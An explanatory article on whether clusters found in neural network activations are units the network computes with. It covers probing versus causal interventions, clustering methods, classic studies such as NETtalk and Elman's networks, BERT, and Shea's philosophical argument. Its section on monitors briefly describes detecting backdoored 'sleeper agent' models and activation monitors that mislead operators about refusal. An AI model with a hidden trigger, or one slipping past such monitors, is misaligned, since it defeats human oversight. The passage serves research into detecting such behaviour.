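# Do neural networks compute with the clusters found in their activations?

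## Clusters, decodable information and computational units

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of steps. Its designers choose the steps, and training sets the numbers that govern them through many small corrections on example data. Researchers who record the lists partway through often find that they fall into groups with an obvious common theme. For example, the lists for photographs of cats may be close to one another and far from the lists for photographs of dogs. The recordings cannot show whether the network uses these groups, because a grouping can be obvious to an observer and still have no effect on anything the network computes afterwards.

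### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes in steps called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear rule such as replacing every negative result with zero, and passes on the new list. The list that a layer produces for one input is an *activation*. A list of 4,000 numbers specifies a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, just as a list of two specifies a point on a map. The *activation space* of a layer is the space of all the lists it could produce. A *cluster* is a set of activations that are closer to one another than to the rest, under some stated measure of distance, and its *centroid* is the average of its members.

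Most current chatbots run on one kind of network, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each of them, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of networks, write the stream after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

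Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention term is added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) *Attention* moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a set of weights over the tokens (in a chatbot, only that token and the ones before it) and adds a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, then transforms each position separately. Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers have written so far. A researcher who records the stream may therefore still find what a layer wrote ten layers earlier, long after the network has finished using it.

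Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a philosophical account of what it takes for a network to represent something, divides the network at the activation under study. The upstream system produces the activation, and the downstream system turns it into an output. The inputs and the upstream system determine how the activations cluster, but whether the network computes with those clusters depends on the downstream system.

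### Three readers of the same four activations

Suppose, for example, that a layer produces activations with two coordinates, and four inputs give first coordinates of -0.2, 0.1, 9.8 and 10.3. The second coordinate is unrelated to the first and varies too little to affect the grouping. Any sensible clustering method puts the first two activations in one cluster and the last two in another, with centroids at -0.05 and 10.05 along the first coordinate.

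Three different downstream systems, or readers, could take these activations as input. Reader A outputs 1 if the first coordinate exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise. Reader B doubles the first coordinate. Reader C reads only the second coordinate.

| First coordinate | Cluster | Output of A | Output of B | Output of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.2 | low | 0 | -0.4 | depends on second coordinate only |
| 0.1 | low | 0 | 0.2 | depends on second coordinate only |
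| 9.8 | high | 1 | 19.6 | depends on second coordinate only |
| 10.3 | high | 1 | 20.6 | depends on second coordinate only |

A plot of the four points would look the same whichever reader came next, but only reader A uses the clusters as units. The first coordinate affects reader A's output only through which side of 5 it lies on, so 9.8 and 10.3 have the same effect. Reader B depends heavily on the first coordinate, but it distinguishes 9.8 from 10.3 and doesn't use the division into two groups. The clusters make no difference to reader C.

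### Four claims about a cluster

Four claims are easy to run together here, and they need progressively more evidence:

1. The activations form clusters.
2. A property of the input is *decodable* from the activations, meaning that a separate predictor can recover it.
3. The network's output depends on that property, as the activations carry it.
4. Later computation treats the members of a cluster alike, and depends on which cluster an activation belongs to.

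The evidence for decodability usually comes from a *probe*, a small predictor trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's sentiment, from recorded activations. The simplest kind computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are fitted on labelled examples, and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. In the toy case, a probe that tests whether the first coordinate exceeds 5 separates low from high without error, whether the activations go to reader A or reader C. A probe also doesn't need clusters. If the first coordinates were spread evenly from 0 to 10, a probe could still recover them.

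High probe accuracy can have more than one explanation. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe for part of speech may be picking up word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, and that a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and comparing the two accuracies. But a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present. In his review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asked whether the model uses what the probe finds, and observed that early researchers had largely assumed that it does.

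To show *causal use*, a researcher has to change the information in the activations and observe the output. The results can differ sharply from what a probe suggested. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where the correct closing bracket depends on the most recent unclosed opener. A probe recovered nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth. But removing the directions the probe used did not reduce accuracy on widely separated pairs in the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing position to its matching opener reduced accuracy by about 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a randomly chosen link.

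So depth was decodable, but the network seemed to work without it. However, these models have two layers and one attention head each, and a different intervention, reported in an appendix to the same work, did have an effect. Removing probe-aligned directions from the vectors that set the attention weights cut attention to the correct opener by 0.78 to 0.89, from a starting value close to 1. A finding that a network does not use some information therefore applies to where and how that information was removed, and may not hold elsewhere in the same network.

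Activations can also affect a prediction when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined *vision transformers* that count objects. These are transformers whose tokens are patches of an image. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the object tokens, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the corresponding activations flipped predictions, although probes recovered little about the count. A low probe score is thus poor evidence that the activations at a position have no effect on the output. The middle-layer activations may encode the count in a form the probes miss, or they may carry an intermediate signal from which later layers compute it. Replacing the activations can't by itself distinguish these possibilities.

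Causal use does not establish the fourth claim. Reader B's output, for example, depends on the first coordinate but ignores the grouping. Published work sometimes assumes this further step. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, cluster the activations at several layers of an image classifier and describe each input by the sequence of clusters it passes through. They hypothesise that a network will treat two inputs with the same sequence similarly. To test whether the sequences reflect what a network has learned, they trained a classifier on pictures of cats and dogs, most of which had a coloured patch, red for cats and blue for dogs. Its accuracy was 96.5% with the patches in place and 54%, close to guessing, once they randomised the colours. The sequences matched the colours almost perfectly. Of the 4,578 images that shared one sequence, 4,576 had a blue patch.

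That is good evidence that the classifier relies on patch colour, since changing the colours changed its answers. It is weaker evidence that the classifier uses the clusters. Nobody replaced one activation with another from the same cluster to see whether the classifier behaved the same, and a downstream system that responded to the degree of redness, as reader B responds to its coordinate, could have produced the same table of paths and colours. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also trained a second predictor to guess the network's output from the path alone, and it agreed with the network about 90% of the time on a task with five hair colours. But a path can predict the output even if the network does not use the division into clusters. They describe the method as offering statistical correlation rather than causal guarantees.

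### A working definition of a computational unit

The fourth claim needs a sharper form before anyone can test it. The following working definition is this reference's own. A cluster is a *computational unit*, with respect to some output, if:

- replacing an activation with another from the same cluster leaves the relevant output unchanged within a stated tolerance;
- replacing it with an activation from a different cluster changes that output as membership of the new cluster predicts;
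- both of these hold on inputs that played no part in finding the clusters.

In symbols, let $D(h)$ be the relevant output when the downstream half runs from activation $h$ with everything else held fixed, let $c(h)$ be the cluster of $h$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerance. Then $|D(h') - D(h)| \leq \varepsilon$ whenever $c(h') = c(h)$. Whenever $c(h') \neq c(h)$, $D(h')$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the value predicted for $c(h')$, and that value differs from $D(h)$ by more than $\varepsilon$.

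The word "relevant" is needed because one activation usually carries several kinds of information. Suppose a language model's activations cluster by whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Swapping the activations for "dogs" and "cats", both plural, may well change what the model writes about the animals. The clusters can still count as units of grammatical number as long as the swap doesn't change the choice between "is" and "are".

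The tolerance needs more care, because almost any reader would pass with a loose one. Reader B's outputs differ by 0.6 within the low cluster and by 1.0 within the high one, while the two clusters are about 20 apart. With a tolerance of 0.1, only reader A passes, but with a tolerance of 2, reader B would pass too. A researcher has to set the tolerance beforehand, based on which differences in the output matter. The requirement for new inputs guards against trivial success. Making every recorded activation its own cluster would satisfy the first condition automatically, because no cluster would contain two activations to swap.

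Parts of this definition have precedents in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), which gives a mathematical account of when a simple description of a network is faithful to its detailed workings. One of its operations, *value merge*, collapses many values of a variable into one. The paper illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird has learned to peck at any shade of red, it is misleading to say that crimson made it peck, because scarlet would have done as well. For the bird, all shades of red belong to one unit. The paper also defines *interchange interventions*, which set part of a network to the value it would have taken on another input, and it allows an abstraction to hold approximately, within a tolerance.

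Harding sets out three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: they bear information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and an activation can in principle misrepresent the property. For example, a model might reject "John danced waltzes across the room", possibly because it has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. An activation in the wrong place leads the downstream system to process the input as if it had a property it lacks. Under the working definition, a swap across clusters should have a similar effect. Reader B could meet all three of Harding's criteria, but the working definition also requires equal treatment within the cluster.

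### What monitors and editors need to know

Decodability can be enough for someone who only wants an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe a simple detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. It distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, without any account of the mechanism. A monitor becomes unreliable when its operator draws conclusions about behaviour from a cluster that the behaviour does not depend on. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warns that features of the activations which are not features of the model can mislead even where monitoring is the only aim. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in three chat models. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of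 the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Harmful requests that the models went on to accept still fell mostly on the harmful side at the earlier position. For these requests, a monitor at that position would usually be right that the request was harmful, but an operator who took the cluster as a sign of refusal would wrongly expect the model to refuse. The problem is more serious for someone who edits activations to change behaviour, because moving them out of a cluster does nothing if the downstream system resembles reader C, and changes the behaviour gradually instead of abruptly, as the editor had expected, if it resembles reader B.

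## What cluster analysis finds inside networks

Researchers have run cluster analysis on neural networks since the 1980s, and the procedure has changed little. They pass a set of inputs through a trained network, record the activations at one layer and choose a measure of distance. An algorithm sorts the activations into groups, and people then look for something the members of each group have in common. None of these steps involves the later layers, which take the activations as input.

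### Distances and algorithms

The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the activations, not their lengths. The choice of measure can change which points are grouped together. By Euclidean distance, (1, 1) is much closer to (1, 3) than to (10, 10), but by cosine distance it is closer to (10, 10), which lies in the same direction.

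*K-means* is the simplest of the common algorithms. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts from k provisional centroids, often picked at random. It assigns each activation to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its activations, and repeats both steps until no activation changes cluster. Neither step can increase the total squared distance from the activations to their centroids,

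$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{h \in C_j} \lVert h - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

where $C_j$ is the $j$-th cluster and $\mu_j$ is its centroid.

Suppose the activations are (0, 0), (2, 0), (6, 4) and (7, 5), with k = 2 and provisional centroids P at (0, 0) and Q at (2, 0). The squared distance from (6, 4) is 36 + 16 = 52 to P and 16 + 16 = 32 to Q, so (6, 4) is assigned to Q. So is (7, 5), whose squared distance is 74 to P and 50 to Q. Only (0, 0) is assigned to P, so P stays where it is, while Q moves to (5, 3), the average of (2, 0), (6, 4) and (7, 5). The squared distance from (2, 0) is now 4 to P and 18 to Q, so it switches to P. The centroids move to (1, 0) and (6.5, 4.5), and after that nothing changes.

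K-means returns k clusters whatever the data look like. The result looks natural here because the four points form two obvious pairs. If the points were instead spread evenly between 0 and 10, k-means with k = 2 would still split them near 5, where there is no gap.

Hierarchical clustering starts with every activation as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, which produces a tree. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between clusters. *Complete linkage* uses the distance between their two farthest members, and *Ward's method* merges the pair that adds least to the squared distances within clusters. Cutting the tree closer to its leaves gives more and smaller clusters. Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN look for tightly packed regions and label the remaining points as noise. They don't need the number of clusters in advance, but they do need other settings,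 such as the minimum cluster size.

### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, described NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds. It takes in a window of seven letters and outputs the sound of the middle one. Between input and output is a hidden layer of 80 units. Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the hidden activations for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as the hard "c", and built a tree from the averages using Euclidean distance and complete linkage. The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. It next divided the vowels by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound.

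Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees matched apart from some details, so they were probably not an accident of one training run. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also wrote that patterns of activity in different networks "served the same function, such as distinguishing vowels and consonants", but the trees can't establish a function. The only damage they report was adding random amounts to all the weights, which tests the network's general robustness rather than the role of any cluster. Some separation between vowels and consonants was also likely because the hidden layer feeds directly into an output code that describes sounds by how the mouth produces them, mostly with height for vowels and with features such as "stop" or "fricative" for consonants. The philosopher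 Nicholas Shea later drew on NETtalk to argue that clusters can be a network's units.

### Word classes in Elman's recurrent networks

Elman (1990) applied the method to a *simple recurrent network* trained to predict the next word in a stream of text. With each new word, the network also receives a copy of its previous hidden activation, so it keeps some information about earlier words. The text consisted of 10,000 two- and three-word sentences made from 29 words. Elman gave each word its own input unit, so the inputs did not encode that "cat" is more similar to "mouse" than to "smash".

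Elman (1990) trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in simple sentences. He then averaged the hidden activations for each word over all its contexts and applied hierarchical clustering to the 29 averages. The resulting tree split into nouns and verbs. The verbs divided by whether they take an object, and the nouns divided into animate and inanimate, with humans, animals, food and breakable objects on separate branches.

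Averaging alone might produce such a tree. Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that the hidden activation depends heavily on the preceding words. Words of one class tend to follow similar words, so their average activations would be similar even without learning. Elman therefore clustered all of the roughly 27,000 individual activations. He reported that they formed the same tree and that no occurrence of a word fell in another word's branch.

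Another of his tests suggests how much the context contributes. He replaced "man" throughout the text with a new word, "zog", and ran the text through the network without further training. The average for "zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held. The network had never been trained on "zog", so the word's place must come from the words before it.

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a similar network on sentences from Elman's grammar and found that the tree depends on how one averages the hidden activations. Averaging by the current word, as Elman had done, separated nouns from verbs poorly, but averaging by the word to be predicted separated them well. Their network predicted less accurately than Elman's, with an error of 0.2 against 0.05, which may explain part of the difference from his tree. They then computed,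 without the network, the probabilities of the words that follow each word. Clustering these probabilities gave a tree very similar to the one from averaging by the current word.

The clusters also depend on where the cluster tree is cut. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on strings from a finite-state grammar, a diagram of nodes in which each step to the next node adds a letter. The hidden activations clustered by node, and within each cluster they divided again by the path that led there. One cut through the tree therefore recovers the grammar, while a lower one groups activations by recent letters. Which grouping matters for the network's output depends on whether the output layer treats different paths to the same node alike.

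Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, observed that the categories found so far were static and did not capture a word's role in a particular sentence. For example, "window" is a noun in both "The rock broke the window" and "The window broke", but it is the object of the first sentence and the subject of the second. For sentences with relative clauses, Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most.

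### A thousand clusters in BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, applied hierarchical clustering to the activations of BERT, an early transformer language model. They began with 250,000 news sentences, about 5 million tokens. Their clustering algorithm, Ward's method, needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 points, so they cut the tokens to about 210,000. They dropped words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and grammatical words such as "the". The clusters therefore describe BERT's activations for fairly rare content words.

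Dalvi and colleagues set the number of clusters at 1,000 per layer by hand, after two standard methods for choosing it gave unreliable results. Annotators examined 279 of the final layer's clusters and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. One cluster held decimal numbers used as percentages, and its neighbour in the tree held decimals used for sums of money. The clusters matched standard parts of speech less closely. Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters had at least 90% of their tokens in one part of speech, and this rose to 50% when the researchers merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes.

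They concluded from these clusters that BERT treats numbers in various ways, and they presented the method as interpretation from the model's perspective. They also found "housekeeper" grouped with words for female relatives in a sentence that gave no indication of gender, and warned that predictions based on such groupings could be biased. The clusters show that the final layer's activations for percentages and sums of money differ systematically, but the study did not examine whether BERT treats all percentages alike when making predictions. The 87% also has no baseline, because the annotators did not judge clusters from an untrained network.

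When Dalvi and colleagues tried to add new words to the clusters, assigning each word to the nearest centroid worked badly because the clusters were irregular in shape. They trained a classifier instead, which reached a precision of 75% on held-out data. The irregular shapes also matter for any experiment that replaces an activation with its cluster's centroid, because the centroid may lie where no real activations fall.

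They called a cluster only a candidate concept until annotators found a meaning for it. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses the same clustering procedure but counts every cluster as a latent concept.

### Twelve clusters or mostly noise

The choice of clustering algorithm had a large effect in an analysis of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model move through a grid, presented as text, to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model reasoned in writing before each move. The researchers averaged the residual stream at layer 15 over each sentence of this reasoning and sampled 25,000 of the 153,622 averages. They compressed each one from 2,880 numbers to 100, which kept 78% of the variance, and rescaled it to length 1.

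HDBSCAN labelled 77.1% of the sentences as noise, meaning that it placed them in no dense group. For their main analysis, Okcu and colleagues used k-means with 12 clusters, which scored well on standard measures of separation among the methods that assign every sentence to a cluster. Assigning every sentence makes it easy to count how often each cluster occurs, but k-means does this whether or not the data form distinct groups. If most sentences do lie outside dense groups, the boundaries between the 12 clusters may run through a continuous spread of points. HDBSCAN's result doesn't prove this, because density is hard to estimate in many dimensions and the share of noise depends on the settings.

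The clusters corresponded only weakly to categories that people can name. When the sentences were separately labelled by function, such as reading the grid or working out a move, the normalised mutual information between the labels and the clusters was 0.131, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). So Okcu and colleagues referred to the clusters by number.

The clusters did correlate with decisions. Okcu and colleagues defined *commitment* as the point after which the model's preferred move, measured by forcing an immediate answer, no longer changes. Cluster 11 became 12.8 percentage points more common after commitment, and cluster 5 became 9.8 points less common. Because late reasoning may differ from early reasoning regardless of commitment, they also compared each commitment sentence with a sentence from the same decision, matched for position. Cluster 10 accounted for 14.0% of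 the commitment sentences and 5.9% of the matched ones. This comparison covers only the commitment sentence, so the shifts in clusters 11 and 5 may still partly reflect ordinary progress through the reasoning.

Another control compared sentences where the preferred move changed with shuffled positions in the same decision. Four clusters were 1.33 to 1.65 times as frequent at the real changes. All four were over-represented both in changes from a good move to a bad one and in changes from bad to good. Okcu and colleagues concluded that the clusters are associated with revising a decision in general, not specifically with noticing an error.

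These controls make it less likely that the correlations come from timing alone, but they don't test whether the model uses the clusters. In a separate experiment, Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with a particular move to activations at the last few reasoning tokens, rather than shifting activations from one cluster to another. The model produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of equal size.

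### When the number of clusters is the finding

Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the responses formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver, and called this sameness an "Artificial Hivemind". A separate network, an embedding model, turned each finished response into a list of numbers, and these lists were clustered rather than the 25 models' activations. Deciding how many clusters there are is the same problem for both kinds of data.

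Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and 12 topics. They also re-analysed 2,150 responses about time that the original team had supplied, which came from a different set of 43 models. The original plot showed only the two directions of greatest variance, and in the new data those two directions carried just 25% to 41% of the variance.

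They then clustered the responses in many more dimensions with HDBSCAN, a mixture model and a spectral method. The mixture model treats the responses as draws from several overlapping distributions, and they chose the number of distributions with a statistical criterion that penalises extra ones. The spectral method links each response to its nearest neighbours and estimates the number of groups that are only loosely linked to each other.

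| Method | Clusters per topic, new responses | Clusters, original team's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model, 128 dimensions | 22–41 | 42 |
| Mixture model, 256 dimensions | 20–52 | 44 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 |
| Spectral method | 4–23 | 4 |

Every method returned more than two clusters, except HDBSCAN and the spectral method at deliberately coarse settings. Two is therefore a poor description, but the methods disagree on a better number, with estimates for the original team's responses ranging from 4 to 44. A mixture model may also need several distributions to cover one irregular group, so its count may not equal the number of distinct ideas.

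Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each of their new responses compared time to, without using the embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%; some responses contained several comparisons. In the original team's responses, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The responses were concentrated around a single image, though many rarer ones also appeared.

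### What observation alone supports

The clusters that an analysis finds depend on the dataset, the distance measure, the number of clusters, and any averaging or compression done beforehand. Researchers can test how well the clusters hold up by changing the sample, the algorithm or the network's starting weights, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg did when they compared three versions of NETtalk. A grouping that persists through all of these changes is a reliable fact about the activations, but it is compatible with any of the three readers in the earlier example.

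## The argument that clusters are a network's units, and the objections

Cluster analysis leaves out the later layers, but the way networks work and learn may still make clusters important to their computation. Shea (2003) argued in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that it does, at least in some networks, and published a version of the argument as a journal article in 2007.

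He started from the fact that trained networks often give correct answers for inputs outside their training data. A network's weights determine all its outputs, but networks that learn the same task usually end up with quite different weights, so a list of weights doesn't show what their successes have in common. He wanted a description of how a network works that leaves out the particular weights, can apply to several networks, and helps to explain success on new inputs. The items in that description would be the network's *vehicles of content*, the internal states that carry information about the input. He proposed that these vehicles are clusters of whole activations, whereas many researchers had assumed that each number in a hidden activation was one.

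### From proximity to content

The argument has four steps:

1. Activations that are close together are similar inputs to the next layer. The weights stay fixed after training, so any difference in the next layer's response must come from a difference between the activations.
2. Proximity is the only built-in way to make the next layer treat activations alike. Particular weights may also bring distant activations together, but proximity works whatever the weights are.
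3. When a trained network classifies new inputs correctly, their activations often fall into clusters that the training inputs had already formed.
4. The network therefore handles a new input as it handled the training inputs in the same cluster. This would keep producing correct answers only by luck unless the inputs in a cluster shared some property that matters to the task. The cluster represents that property.

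Shea did not claim that every network works this way. He attributed content to clusters only under four conditions:

- the network correctly classifies some inputs that differ from its training inputs;
- the new inputs fall into the same hidden-layer clusters as training inputs;
- they do so because they share some property with those training inputs;
- that property is relevant to the task.

The content of a cluster is then the task-relevant property that its inputs share and that distinguishes them from the inputs in other clusters. In NETtalk, for example, one cluster would represent that the current letter has a vowel sound. If a letter with a consonant sound produces an activation in the vowel cluster, the network has misrepresented it and will usually give a wrong answer.

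### Voltages and positions within a cluster

Shea compares neural networks to digital circuits. In his example, a computer treats any voltage between 0 and 1.4 volts as a 0 and any higher voltage as a 1, so a description of its program doesn't need to mention voltages. On the radical version of his proposal, clusters work like these two ranges, so one can describe the network as turning inputs into clusters and clusters into outputs, without mentioning individual activations.

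The modest version keeps the individual activations but takes the cluster centres as the basic items and treats every activation as a combination of them. If two clusters have centres at (10, 0) and (0, 10), the activation (6, 4) is 0.6 times the first centre plus 0.4 times the second, and it gets its content from both. This version doesn't require equal treatment within a cluster, so it is compatible with Reader B from the earlier example, which doubles the first coordinate. Only the radical version makes clusters units under the working definition.

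Shea conceded that the comparison with voltages is inexact. An activation's position within a cluster may affect later computation, in which case a description in terms of clusters alone would lose information. He therefore allowed several levels of description, with a finer level to capture differences that the coarser one omits.

This makes the radical version hard to refute. If every difference within a cluster belongs to a finer level, no experiment on the cluster's members can count against the claim that it is a unit. The claim is testable only if its defender fixes the relevant output and the tolerance in advance, as the working definition requires. Computer engineers settle this by using transistors that switch at a set voltage, but training does not require a hidden layer to have anything comparable.

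### What proximity guarantees

Activations need not be close together for the next layer to treat them alike. For example, a layer that uses only the first coordinate gives the same output for (0, 0) and (0, 50), although the two points are 50 apart. Shea accepted that networks bring distant points together, and thought they must do so to succeed. He claimed that only proximity ensures similar treatment regardless of the weights.

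That claim has a precise form. For a typical layer $f$, there is a number $L$, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a distance, such that

$$\lVert f(h') - f(h) \rVert \leq L \, \lVert h' - h \rVert$$

for any two activations $h$ and $h'$. Activations that are close enough must therefore produce similar responses. But $L$ depends on the weights, and so does what counts as close enough. Consider a layer that applies a smooth but steep threshold at 5:

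$$f(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1000(h-5)}}$$

It turns 4.99 into about 0.00005 and 5.01 into about 0.99995, which are at opposite ends of its range, but it gives almost the same response to 5.01 and 10. Here $L$ is 250, so the inequality limits the difference between the responses to 4.99 and 5.01 to at most 5. This doesn't restrict them, because every response lies between 0 and 1.

Even where $L$ is small, the inequality concerns only distances, not clusters. It holds for reader B with $L = 2$, although reader B does not use the division into two groups. It can also give more reason to expect similar treatment of two points in different clusters than of two points in the same cluster. For example, if two parallel rows of closely spaced points are each 10 long and lie 3 apart, a density-based method would make each row a cluster. But the two ends of a row are 10 apart, while a point and its neighbour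 in the other row are only 3 apart. Shea avoided this problem by requiring every member of a cluster to be relatively close to every other. Clusters in real networks need not be so compact, and Dalvi and colleagues found irregularly shaped ones in BERT.

His networks were also simpler than transformers. They were plain feedforward networks, in which information reaches later layers only through the next layer. In a transformer, later layers can read information from the residual stream that the next layer did not use, so they may treat two activations differently even if the next layer treats them similarly.

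### Generalisation with idle clusters

The explanation of correct answers on new inputs has a separate gap, because none of the four conditions covers what later layers do with the clusters. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs, and its last hidden layer encodes the answer in both of its two coordinates. Photographs of cats produce activations near (0, -0.2), and photographs of dogs produce activations near (10, 0.2). The output layer uses only the sign of the second coordinate.

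This network meets all four conditions. It classifies new photographs correctly, and they fall into the existing clusters because they show cats or dogs, which is what the task is about. But the large gap between the clusters has no effect on the network's answers. If a researcher set the first coordinate to 0 for every photograph, the clusters would nearly merge and the network would still give the same answers.

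Swapping whole activations between photographs would not reveal this, because both coordinates would change together. The clusters would even meet the working definition on ordinary photographs. The researcher has to change the first coordinate alone to learn that the network doesn't use it.

Shea did propose a test that involves changing activations. A researcher would alter the weights to subtract, from every activation, any component in the direction of one cluster. He predicted that the network would then answer correctly no more often than chance on inputs from that cluster, while its answers on other inputs would be relatively unaffected. If an activation combines several components, the network should still use the remaining ones. For example, if it had represented an animal as hairy, a pet and docile, removing the docile component should make it treat the animal like one it had represented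 as just hairy and a pet.

This test would detect the idle gap, but it can't distinguish reader A from reader B. Setting the first coordinate to 0 changes reader A's output for the high cluster from 1 to 0 and leaves its output for the low cluster at 0. Reader B's outputs for the high cluster fall from about 20 to 0, while those for the low cluster hardly change. Both results fit the prediction, although only reader A gives every member of a cluster the same output.

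Similarities between networks also fail to show that networks compute with clusters. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into five colours. The networks had 1 to 10 hidden units and received the colours in four encodings. For each network, Laakso and Cottrell ranked all pairs of samples by the distance between their hidden activations. The rankings were similar across all networks with at least three hidden units. Shea took this as proof that networks with different designs can share the same contents, but noted that the test does not measure clustering directly.

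Townsend (2023) extended the method to networks that classified colours by hue, saturation or lightness. Networks doing the same task had consistent arrangements of activations, both between categories and within them. Townsend concluded that this arrangement's resemblance to the structure of the colours explains more about the networks than clusters do. This is a reason not to dismiss position within a cluster too quickly. But Townsend also reports that the shared arrangement included content the networks did not use, so finding the same structure in several networks is weak evidence that any of them uses it.

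### Distance weighted by its effect

Shea himself suggested using the next layer to refine the clusters, because the same distance between activations may affect that layer a great deal in one part of activation space and hardly at all in another. In his *processing topography analysis*, a researcher measures how much a small change at each possible activation of a layer alters the next layer's response. The researcher draws boundaries where the response changes sharply, then merges clusters that have no boundary between them and divides clusters that a boundary crosses.

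On the three readers, this procedure does much better than distance alone. Reader A's output changes only at 5, so the one boundary falls between the two clusters. Reader B's output changes at the same rate everywhere, so no place stands out as a boundary. Reader C doesn't respond to the first coordinate, so nothing separates low from high. The procedure would also show that the gap in the cat and dog network is idle.

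However, Shea treated the refinement as optional and suggested adjusting the threshold for a sharp change until the number of regions was of the same order as the number of ordinary clusters. He also wanted the final division to give each cluster a simple content. Both choices favour groups that people already recognise. Without them, the boundaries would depend only on the network's response, and there might be far more or far fewer regions than clusters.

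Azhar proposed in 2016 to define the regions by the output they produce. Townsend illustrates this with a network whose two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, feed a single output,

$$y = \tanh(2h_1 + 3h_2 + 0.3)$$

The sign of $y$ gives the network's answer, so the line $2h_1 + 3h_2 + 0.3 = 0$ divides activation space into two regions. The point (0, 0) gets a different answer from the nearby point (0, -0.2) but the same answer as the distant point (5, 5), because $2h_1 + 3h_2 + 0.3$ is positive at (0, 0) and (5, 5) and negative at (0, -0.2). Azhar calls such regions polytopes, though that name more often refers to a network's linear regions, which are another proposed alternative to clusters as the network's units. To decide what a region represents, he finds the class of input with which it shares the most information, a measure that can be high even when some inputs are misclassified.

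The network gives the same answer everywhere within a region of this kind, which is not guaranteed within a cluster. But such regions exist however the activations are distributed, and the line would still divide the space in two if activations were spread evenly over it. Immediately before the output, the regions also add little to a list of the network's answers, because the answers define them. A researcher could learn more from regions at an earlier layer, where it is less obvious which differences between activations will affect the answer.

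### Can a cluster cause anything?

Shea also considered the objection that belonging to a cluster seems to have no causal effect. A particular activation, multiplied by particular weights, produces the next activation, and that account appears complete without any reference to clusters.

He replied that the same puzzle arises wherever one system can be described at two levels, such as biology and physics, a computer's program and its voltages, or thoughts and brain processes. He argued that anyone who accepts that a computer's 0s and 1s can be causes should not reject clusters merely because they have an underlying physical description. In his account, clustering is a property of the whole network, whose weights and activation rule determine which clusters form. The researcher picks out the clusters that are caused by suitable inputs and lead to suitable outputs.

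This answers the general objection, but it does not show that any given cluster is a cause. Membership of the high cluster causes reader A's output of 1 in the same sense that redness, rather than the specific shade of crimson, made Yablo's bird peck. For reader B, membership is only part of the cause, and for reader C it is not a cause. The defence therefore works best for clusters that already satisfy the working definition, and experiments are needed to determine whether a cluster does.

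### Four ways that clusters and computation can come apart

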